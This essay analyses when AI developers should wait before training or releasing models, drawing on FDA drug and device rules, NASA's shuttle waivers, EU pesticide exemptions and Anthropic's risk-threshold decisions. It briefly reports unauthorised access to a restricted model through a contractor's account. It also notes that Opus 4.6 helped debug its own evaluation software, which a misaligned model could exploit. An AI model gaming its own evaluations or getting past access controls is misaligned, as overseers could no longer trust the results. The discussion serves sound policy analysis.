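Recent leads have been short. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached first place on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Google offered it first to organisations that defend computer systems against attack. Thirteen days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all its paying users with a score six points higher, according to the Spanish site Xataka's *Google tuvo el mejor modelo de IA durante trece días*. The next day, Google opened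 Carbon to paying developers and its top subscribers, at a quarter of Fable's price until the end of the month.

Google had always intended to widen access, so the timing may be a coincidence. Xataka thinks Anthropic's release forced Google to widen it when it did. If so, Google ended restrictions it had presented as a precaution in response to a rival's launch.

Google is also releasing models faster. By early September it had released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, while its flagship fell behind (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). From the end of September it released four Gemini 4 models in under 50 days, according to *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI took 75 days to produce its next top model. Some users complained that it was too cautious, and a few said they would switch to Gemini.

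Complaints online are weak evidence of what customers will do, but Anthropic's sales give some support to the idea that customers leave when a rival's product is better. Mowshowitz notes that revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter, and links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful in practice than competing ones, though he also mentions seasonal effects. Since the company still grew by 45% in a bad quarter, *m* may be large in dollars and still affordable.

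The weekly cost of waiting has probably grown with the business. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic took in $386m in 2024 and $4.58bn in 2025. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026, against $2.5bn in the same period a year earlier. If a new model raises revenue by the same percentage each time, a week's delay now costs Anthropic about 13 times as much as it did a year earlier. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two business customers provide about a fifth of its revenue. Losing both for one quarter would cost about $3.4bn at the third-quarter rate, nearly seven times the figure for *m* in the example.

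Anthropic has also promised to spend more than $70bn on computing power over the next 12 months, and it cannot cancel most of its long-term agreements. The company must pay these bills whether or not it waits, so they are not a cost of waiting, but they leave it less able to absorb a bad quarter. It could still pay for a six-week wait many times over. The $80bn loss that the press reported for the first half of 2026 overstates the strain. Mowshowitz explains that most of it came from revaluing financial notes as the share price rose, and that Anthropic still had $131bn of the $141bn it had raised.

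### The flotation and the share price

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3bn at $83 a share, above the expected range, and the shares opened at $111.50. A listed company's share price reacts to its announcements, so the flotation could make deployment delays harder to defend.

Ordinary shareholders have little direct power to object. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. The company must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But each founder planned to keep stock worth more than $18bn, according to Business Today, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $900m on paper.

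The first test came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares had dipped below $83 the week before (Parekh). They rose about 7% at the opening (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed 15.9% higher at $106.45 (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If investors had expected the delay to do serious damage, the price should have fallen.

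The day's rise in the share price doesn't show that investors reward caution. With about 18 billion shares in total, the rise was worth some $260bn, far more than six weeks of training could plausibly explain. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced many funds to buy it. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so part of the news was old. Nolan writes that there were also unconfirmed rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Amodei's announcement also came with a proposal to slow every frontier developer by law, which would reduce what Anthropic loses to rivals when it waits.

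Anthropic's prospectus warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show how large Anthropic expects these effects to be. Business Today reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had delayed its own stock market listing to deal with safety concerns.

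### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also reward good practice. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts people who care about it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

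In the calculation above, this would give the developer a further gain from waiting. If a reputation for waiting brought in staff and customers worth more than $0.7bn, the developer would wait without any change in the law or any agreement with its rivals.

Some evidence suggests that practices spread between developers. Anthropic finished training a Mythos-class model in February 2026 but at first gave it only to selected partners for cyber defence work. The public got access in June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Google later released Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, an approach that Tom's Hardware compares with Anthropic's. But Anthropic's restricted period lasted four months and Google's two weeks, so a rival can copy the general form of a practice while avoiding most of its cost.

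Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" in its handling of Mythos, as Tech Trenches reports. He was answering critics who accused the company of caring only about winning, and Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that he also cited the company's refusal to serve firms under Chinese control. These examples show that a developer will sometimes accept a loss, but not that the loss attracted enough recruits or customers to make up for it. Amodei offers no figures for that part of the argument.

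A company can also suffer in the labour market. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, according to Nolan, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the flotation. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. Anthropic announced the delay a few weeks after METR's report, so the company's critics may have had some influence.

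Outsiders also need to know that a delay happened before it can improve a company's reputation. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its next training run, and that nobody outside will see the new one. A company could therefore earn the same praise by announcing a delay to a schedule that had already slipped. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and they could check the dates if Anthropic let them report what they found.

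Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the leading company, because others have more reason to copy it, but that a company that stays ahead also speeds up the field. A developer that waits a long time could lose some of the influence that was supposed to justify waiting. Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and now wants a coordinated slowdown so that no company has to sacrifice its position.

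### When delay harms the public

The public also loses from waiting, which people who write about safety can easily forget. Economists have studied this loss for medicines. In 1962 the US Congress required drug makers to prove that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe, before selling it. Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs by more than half. He found that patients lost much more by going without good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net effect on them was similar to a tax of 5 to 10% on their drug purchases. Later research found that drug innovation had also slowed in Britain, though less sharply, so the law probably does not explain the whole decline.

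Thirty years later, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to faster decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs that were later withdrawn cost at most about 56,000 years of life, although the effect of review deadlines on safety remains disputed.

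Officials may delay too long because the victims of delay are hard to identify. A patient injured by a drug can blame the agency that approved it, but a patient who dies before a drug arrives often does not know that it would have helped. An authoriser blamed only for disasters behaves as if *b* in the calculation were zero and never has a reason to stop testing. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

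The comparison with drugs supports a limit that applies to fewer systems and ends promptly, but it does not show that AI developers should never wait. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. A cyberattack by an AI system can harm people who never used the system, and a developer cannot recall published weights. The drug delays that Peltzman studied also lasted years. If two products offer the same weekly benefit, the one whose possible harm is larger and harder to reverse justifies a longer wait.

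A delay can also leave people without tools they need to protect themselves. A model that finds security flaws helps attackers, but it also helps defenders fix those flaws first. During the restricted period for Mythos, about 50 partners used a preview version to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic figures repeated in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a personal blog. If Anthropic had withheld the model entirely, those partners would have had to look for the flaws without it.

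Giving defenders early access is a good answer to this problem because the public keeps part of the benefit during the wait. But someone has to choose the defenders, and although a large software company is an obvious choice, a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used code may be left out. Unauthorised users can also gain access. Tech Trenches reports that one group used a contractor's account to reach the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it. When this happens, some attackers have the model before most defenders do.

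A limit that covers only public release can widen the gap between what a developer's staff can use and what everyone else can. If METR's estimate is right and progress has doubled in speed, a model held back for four months is now as far ahead of the public version as one held back for eight months would have been a year ago. The developer can also use the model to speed up its own research, offsetting some of the lost sales. This makes the limit easier to comply with, but gives the company an advantage over its customers and the officials who are supposed to oversee it.

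A developer can avoid widening the gap between its own staff and outsiders by delaying training rather than release. Anthropic's postponement of training does not widen the gap, because its own staff don't have the new model either. If the model already exists, the limit can also cover its most sensitive internal uses, such as research on its successor. The developer can also publish what its unreleased models can do, so that outsiders at least know how far behind they are.

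## Deciding that the limit does not apply

A developer that wants to avoid waiting for authorisation can decide that its new model falls outside the limit's trigger, without breaking or rewriting the limit. Often that decision is correct, since most models are not dangerous enough to need separate authorisation. But people tend to judge each new case against the ones that have already passed, so a limit can come to cover much less than it was intended to, even though its wording stays the same. This happened to the US rules for medical devices.

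### How an untested hip reached patients

Before 1976, companies could generally sell medical devices in the United States without prior FDA review. Congress then sorted devices into three classes by risk, as the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) recounts. Congress planned a default limit for the riskiest, Class III, called premarket approval, under which a company could not sell a device until the FDA had approved the evidence for it.

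The law also gave manufacturers an easier route, known as 510(k) after a section of the legislation. A manufacturer tells the FDA that its new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same purpose, and any difference in technology must not raise new questions about safety. If the FDA agrees, the company can sell the device without premarket approval. According to the Institute of Medicine, Congress meant this as a temporary measure while the FDA worked out how to classify the devices already on sale.

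A device that passes in this way can become the predicate for the next one. Suppose reviewers cannot detect a 10% rise in a device's failure rate. If each new version fails 10% more often than the last, the tenth new version fails about 2.6 times as often as the original, even though every comparison looked sound. If the original was already on sale in 1976, it may never have been assessed.

Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced such a chain back from DePuy's ASR hip, in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, and found 95 devices in its ancestry. A manufacturer could also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices, so a new combination of parts could pass without a trial. More generally, they wrote that many predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that doctors no longer used some of them because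 they had worked badly.

The ASR failed unusually often, and patients then needed a second operation to replace it. The Australian registry of joint replacements showed the problem after only nine months of comparison with other conventional hips, according to a passage of the paper quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that in May 2011 the FDA ordered all makers of metal-on-metal hips to study the implants patients already had.

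DePuy and the FDA may well have answered the legal question correctly, because the ASR did resemble its predicates. The FDA checked DePuy's claim independently, but it checked for similarity rather than safety. According to Infection Control Today, a manufacturer could even cite a predicate that its maker had voluntarily recalled, as long as the FDA had not ordered its removal and no court had found it misbranded.

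A clinical trial might have caught the fault, but premarket approval would not have guaranteed a trial. Redberg herself pointed out in an article from UCSF (2013) that even devices on this stricter route do not always go through randomised trials.

In July 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, concluded in a review that the FDA had commissioned that the 510(k) clearance process lacked the legal basis to screen moderate-risk devices reliably. Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011) reports that the institute thought the process could not be reformed to do so, because a finding of equivalence generally required no evidence of safety or effectiveness. The institute did not claim that most devices on the market were unsafe, but it wanted a new system.

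The FDA replied the same day that it was open to improving 510(k) but did not think it should be abolished, and the route remained in place. Metal-on-metal hips had officially been in Class III all along, but manufacturers could keep using 510(k) for device types that predated the 1976 law until the FDA issued a specific order. It issued one for these hips in 2016, 40 years after Congress created the requirement.

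### Comparing a new model with an old one

Some AI rules also use predicates. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, normally requires an independent outside evaluation. A developer can skip it if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also have no reason to foresee a new kind of risk or an increase in an existing one.

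The Code guards against some of the faults of 510(k). A reference model released after the Code's publication must itself have gone through the full risk assessment, which should prevent long chains of comparisons. If a reference model proves not safe enough, the developer has six months to find another or to fully assess every model that relied on it. But a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can also serve as a reference, provided that nobody has good grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Like the hip implants of 1976, it may have had no thorough assessment. The developer makes the comparison and sends its justification to the EU's AI Office, which can question it.

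Anthropic uses a similar comparison under its own policy. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research partly because the model scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This reasoning is sounder than the ASR's because Anthropic had assessed Mythos 5 directly and Sonnet 5 was weaker. But it works only for models behind the frontier, and any mistake in the assessment of Mythos 5 carries over to Sonnet 5.

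### A model that was "not frontier"

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the report on a model's risks and safety tests that usually accompanies a release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson's explanation that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model".

OpenAI had some grounds for this. It already sold models that were better at difficult reasoning, and two days later it released a stronger one, o3, with a system card. But GPT-4.1 scored higher on coding benchmarks than GPT-4.5, which had come with a card two months earlier. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, 21.4 percentage points more than GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1 model family*. The spokesperson's statement did not define "frontier". OpenAI was right if the word means the most capable model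 overall, and probably wrong if it means the most capable in any area that matters for safety.

Outsiders had little to check the decision against. Safety results emerged about a month later, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT and developers had already been building products on it for weeks. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), lower than o3 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini.

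A system card only discloses information, so OpenAI avoided a report rather than an approval. But a default limit on "frontier models" would also depend on what "frontier" means. If a company can decide that before it publishes any test results, it can exempt a model from the limit before anyone else has assessed the risk.

### Mythos 5 and the weapons threshold

Anthropic's thresholds are more specific, but the company still has to interpret them. In June 2026 it decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The *System Card* (2026) says a model crosses this threshold if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic called its decision "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and also thought the model could significantly help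 well-resourced attackers.

Its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be over the threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, using the model. Three teams included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team that had one. Experts estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

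Six equally able teams would produce that result by chance one time in five, so it does not show that the generalists were better. But it is consistent with the worry that specialist knowledge no longer made a difference.

Other evidence, however, suggested that the model's abilities were limited. When five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, every plan had critical gaps. Expert testers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and sometimes went ahead with plans even after finding flaws in them. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. It also expected the model to do worse in real projects than in tests.

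Anthropic's decision is defensible under the wording of the threshold, because helping experts is not the same as replacing them. But that wording leaves out a large part of the danger. If a hostile state already employs the specialists it needs and has a 10% chance of building a new weapon, a model that raises that chance to 20% doubles the danger without replacing anyone.

The Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Outside specialists, including a team from Deloitte, had tested the model and supplied evidence, but they had no vote. Readers of the system card cannot repeat the assessment because the full test materials are withheld, as they could help an attacker.

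Despite the finding, Anthropic added filters to Fable 5, the public version of the model, to pass requests for advanced biological research to an older, weaker model. It planned to give only vetted users access to the advanced biological abilities of Mythos 5. It still thought that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to them, for instance by stealing the weights. In September, Anthropic again placed the updated model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version.

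### Opus 4.6 and the research threshold

Four months before Mythos 5, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Under the policy at the time, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had built tests to rule this out, reasoning that a model too weak to pass them could not do the job.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 passed most of these tests. One test asked it to speed up low-level code for AI chips. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster, and the model made it 427 times faster with an experimental set of tools. On a collection of small research projects, the model scored 0.61. A score below 0.60 would have let Anthropic rule the ability out.

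Since the tests no longer ruled out the ability, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the other five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

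METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises this evidence. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have pressured them, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure. One of the five never directly said the model was below the threshold. The heading of the key question also referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".

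METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but much of the evidence for it did not exist on release day.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision after an internal team reviewed and criticised the case. METR began its official review in March, about a month after the release, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. Staff under time pressure had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it, and Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought the release was correct but that the process behind it was "breaking down".

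For automated research, the finding made little practical difference because Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report, to the standard it required above the threshold, for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It made that promise so that its compliance would not depend on such subjective judgements. It had no similar arrangement for the policy's higher weapons threshold. It admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about ruling out the danger at that threshold and released the model without the next level of protection.

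### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic had handled a similar uncertainty differently in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established whether the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but its policy required the safeguards unless it had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

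Besides filters on requests and answers, the safeguards included more than 100 security controls for the weights. One of these limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as a frontier model. Anthropic could remove the protections if later tests showed the model did not need them. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary standard, ASL-2.

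On the evidence, this classification was right, because the rule depended only on whether Anthropic could exclude the danger, and it could not. Anthropic was still judging its own model, but outsiders had less reason to suspect the result because the company had decided against its own commercial interest. OpenAI later did the same when it placed Astra at its Critical level.

Being cautious was also fairly easy. Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model in this way, so the safeguards were ready. It expected the filters to add only moderately to the cost of running the model and to block some harmless requests. The case therefore does not show that Anthropic would have held the model back for months on the same evidence.

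The clause that covered Opus 4, if read literally, seems to cover Opus 4.6 as well. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" and that its margin below the research threshold was unclear, which is hard to reconcile with being "sufficiently far below" it. Even a cautious trigger can fail if the developer decides how much uncertainty is enough to activate it.

### What should set off the limit

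A limit can apply only once someone shows that a model is dangerous, or it can apply unless someone rules out the danger. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some scale of dangerous ability, and testers can measure a model to within 15 points.

| Measured ability | Applies on proof of danger | Applies unless danger is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | No | No |
| 90 | No | Yes |
| 110 | No | Yes |
| 120 | Yes | Yes |

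The model at 110 is probably over the threshold, but its true ability could be as low as 95, so a trigger that requires proof of being over the threshold misses it. The cautious trigger catches the model at 90, which is probably under the threshold, because that model's true ability could be 105.

The two triggers also give developers opposite incentives for testing. Tests accurate to within five points would prove that the model at 110 was dangerous, so under a rule that requires proof of danger, its developer is better off with crude tests. The same tests would clear the model at 90, so under the cautious rule its developer gains by paying for them.

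Anthropic has found that real models often fall in the uncertain range. When it explained the third version of its policy, it said its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because the science of evaluation could not give definitive answers. That favours the cautious trigger, since a rule that requires a definitive answer may hardly ever apply.

The cautious trigger will catch more harmless models, and how much that matters depends on what the trigger requires. If it requires only filters, as with Opus 4, a false alarm uses some computing power and annoys some users. If it stops a release for months, the public loses whatever the model would have provided in that time. But if it only sends the case to an authoriser, a harmless model with good evidence can pass quickly. A developer can then reasonably use a cautious trigger, provided that the authoriser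 has enough staff.

Neither trigger helps if the developer decides that its model is not "frontier" and so never tests it. Legislators could prevent this by basing the testing requirement on facts that leave less room for interpretation, such as the computing power used in training or a higher score than the company's earlier models on any of a fixed list of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 would have required testing if the list had included coding. Companies would still have reason to avoid the listed benchmarks or dispute the scores, but an outsider could run the same benchmarks on any model the public can use.

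## Exceptions that become routine

Exceptions can weaken a default limit even when the developer accepts that the limit covers its model, because each exception affects how people judge the next request.

Suppose an authoriser lets a hospital group use a restricted model to look for security flaws, and nothing goes wrong. A second group then applies with slightly weaker security. The authoriser can now cite the first success to justify approval, and if she refuses, she has to explain why she is treating similar applicants differently. After 30 approvals, each of which may have been reasonable, a refusal looks arbitrary.

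NASA's space shuttle program is the best-documented example. Two shuttles were destroyed, killing everyone on board, after managers had repeatedly accepted faults that the design did not allow.

### Six waivers before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle off the ground. Each consisted of segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint, the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle program's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them.

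NASA required critical shuttle systems to have a working backup. In the joints of the booster rockets, the backup was a second O-ring, but tests showed that it might not seal once pressure rose in the motor. In December 1982 NASA therefore reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The following March, a week before the next launch, an official at headquarters waived the backup requirement for the joint. Two NASA managers told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which the official denied.

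As more rings came back burnt, NASA accepted more damage. Thiokol calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A test ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held its seal, which left a margin of about 5%. In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a flight two months earlier. The first ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The second had held, but the gas had damaged it too.

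Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under NASA's rules, this blocked further launches until someone resolved the problem or showed that it would not recur. The constraint was a standing default limit, but Mulloy could also waive it, and he did for the next flight. He reasoned that the old leak test had missed a faulty ring and that a test at higher pressure would catch one.

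NASA and Thiokol both knew that the new test's higher pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings and let hot gas through. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage or leaks there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

Mulloy waived the constraint for six consecutive flights. According to the Presidential Commission, the senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Nobody signed a waiver for the seventh flight, which was Challenger's. NASA had asked Thiokol to help clear problems that had been open for more than six months, and Thiokol proposed closing this one, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When investigators asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but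 staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, so the constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review.

The constraint also covered the wrong joint, the one at the nozzle. The seal that failed on Challenger was between two segments of the booster. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that if the damage prediction had been wrong for the nozzle, NASA should also have doubted it for the other joints.

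The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

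### What 24 safe flights showed

The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before. If the chance of losing it was 1 in 50 on each flight, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row was:

0.98<sup>24</sup> ≈ 0.62

A shuttle with a 1-in-50 risk of loss per flight would therefore produce such a record more often than not. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the probability of the same record would be about 0.98. A manager who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should have ended up only 61% confident in the lower one. To rule out a 1-in-50 risk with 95% confidence, NASA would have needed 149 safe flights in a row, which is more than the 135 it flew in total, including the two in which it lost a shuttle.

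The managers also had better evidence than the number of safe returns, because they could measure the damage to the rings. On the eve of the launch, they compared the temperatures of only the flights with ring damage and found no pattern. The Commission added the flights without ring damage. Damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights with rings at 66°F or warmer and on all four with rings at 63°F or colder, and Challenger's rings were at about 31°F.

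### Foam strikes and Columbia

Insulating foam covered the space shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but debris hit the shuttle on every flight. The shuttles kept returning, and managers came to see the strikes as damage to repair between flights.

NASA's one remaining check was to classify any observed loss of foam from the bipod ramp, a wedge near the front of the tank, as an "in-flight anomaly", which required a formal response. In October 2002, a piece from the ramp dented an electronics box on a booster, and for the first time managers did not use that classification. They told the tank's engineers to find the cause, but set the deadline after the next launch and later moved it past Columbia's launch too. Their case for flying was that foam had done no dangerous damage in 112 flights.

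Foam from the same place hit Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, the head of the mission's management team looked up the earlier case for flying and called it "lousy" in an email. She was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA might have had to postpone if the case did not hold up. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers turned them down, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the images that could have shown it. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

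The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) called for an independent engineering authority responsible for NASA's technical requirements "and all waivers to them". The Board had found 4,222 items on the shuttle whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%, and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

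*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports that the newspaper Florida Today reached a different total, counting 1,672 waivers for critical systems, twice as many as when Challenger was lost. The two counts probably used different definitions, but either total was too many for a manager to keep track of. NASA later removed outdated waivers, and Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's deputy manager, said the shorter list would keep attention on real problems.

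NASA granted many of these waivers because it could not redesign or replace the part. A rule that three quarters of the shuttle's critical parts cannot meet is badly written for the shuttle. NASA could have openly replaced it with one the shuttle could meet, and a new waiver would then have been unusual enough for people to notice.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (published on the tenth anniversary of the accident, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She argued that the people working on the boosters mostly followed NASA's rules. When they found unexpected damage, they analysed it, concluded that the shuttle could tolerate it, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. They then judged the next damaged ring against that record instead of the original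 design. Budgets and launch schedules had shaped what everyone saw as normal, so no one had to knowingly choose to risk the crew's lives.

The main criticism of this account is that it blames the managers too little. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, argued that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was an exercise of power. In his view, managers under pressure to launch had heard the warnings and used their authority to override them.

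The Commission's evidence partly supports Perrow. As early as 1977, a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, called it "unacceptable" to leave the joint unchanged. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing that a failure could cost lives, and another Thiokol engineer came to believe the company should stop shipping motors. These engineers had not come to see the damage as normal. Yet Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flights in conditions covered by earlier experience. Vaughan's account therefore explains the 1985 launches fairly well, but Perrow's better explains the night before the Challenger launch.

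The two explanations call for different remedies. If an authoriser's judgement has drifted, an outsider can correct it by comparing each new case with the original standard. That would not have helped Thiokol's engineers the night before the Challenger launch, because they had already objected and needed the power to stop it.

### Emergency permits for banned pesticides

Exceptions can also multiply when many authorities can each grant them under the same rule. In 2018 the European Union banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, a type of insecticide that harms bees. EU law lets a member country authorise an unapproved pesticide for up to 120 days if its crops face a danger that it cannot contain by any other reasonable means. Several countries used this clause to allow the banned insecticides on sugar beet, often year after year.

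Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, counted 236 emergency authorisations for banned pesticides from 2019 to 2022, nearly half of them for neonicotinoids. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed 17 authorisations for sugar beet in 11 countries and concluded in 2021 that all were justified, because farmers either had no alternative or risked breeding pests that resisted the alternatives.

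Both findings can be right. A beet grower may have no other good way, year after year, to keep out the aphids that spread disease. But a need that returns every year is no longer much of an emergency. Growers also sowed the treated seed before anyone knew how bad the aphids would be, so they were using the insecticide as routine protection.

In January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Belgian case that countries could not use the emergency clause to permit seeds treated with a pesticide that the EU had expressly banned for that purpose. Within days, France dropped the exception it had planned for that year. The Court only had to interpret how far the clause could go, which national authorities had been deciding for themselves since the ban. It did not have to decide whether any particular farmer had an alternative.

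### Exemptions from a research pause

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that researchers could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air between mammals. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

The pause initially halted 21 projects. By the time it ended in December 2017, the National Institutes of Health had exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS, according to its director, Francis Collins. Some of the MERS researchers needed a version of the virus that would make mice ill so they could test treatments.

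The exceptions did not quietly replace the rule, even though 10 of the 21 projects received exemptions. The other 11 received none in three years, and the government then openly lifted the pause and introduced a review of individual projects. The agency could also consider each project on its merits because there were so few.

### Who got access to Mythos

AI developers have also begun to grant exceptions, giving selected customers models or abilities that they withhold from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced one such programme on 7 April. The programme gave 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

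Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to deploy models of that class at scale once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try new safeguards on a less risky model first.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

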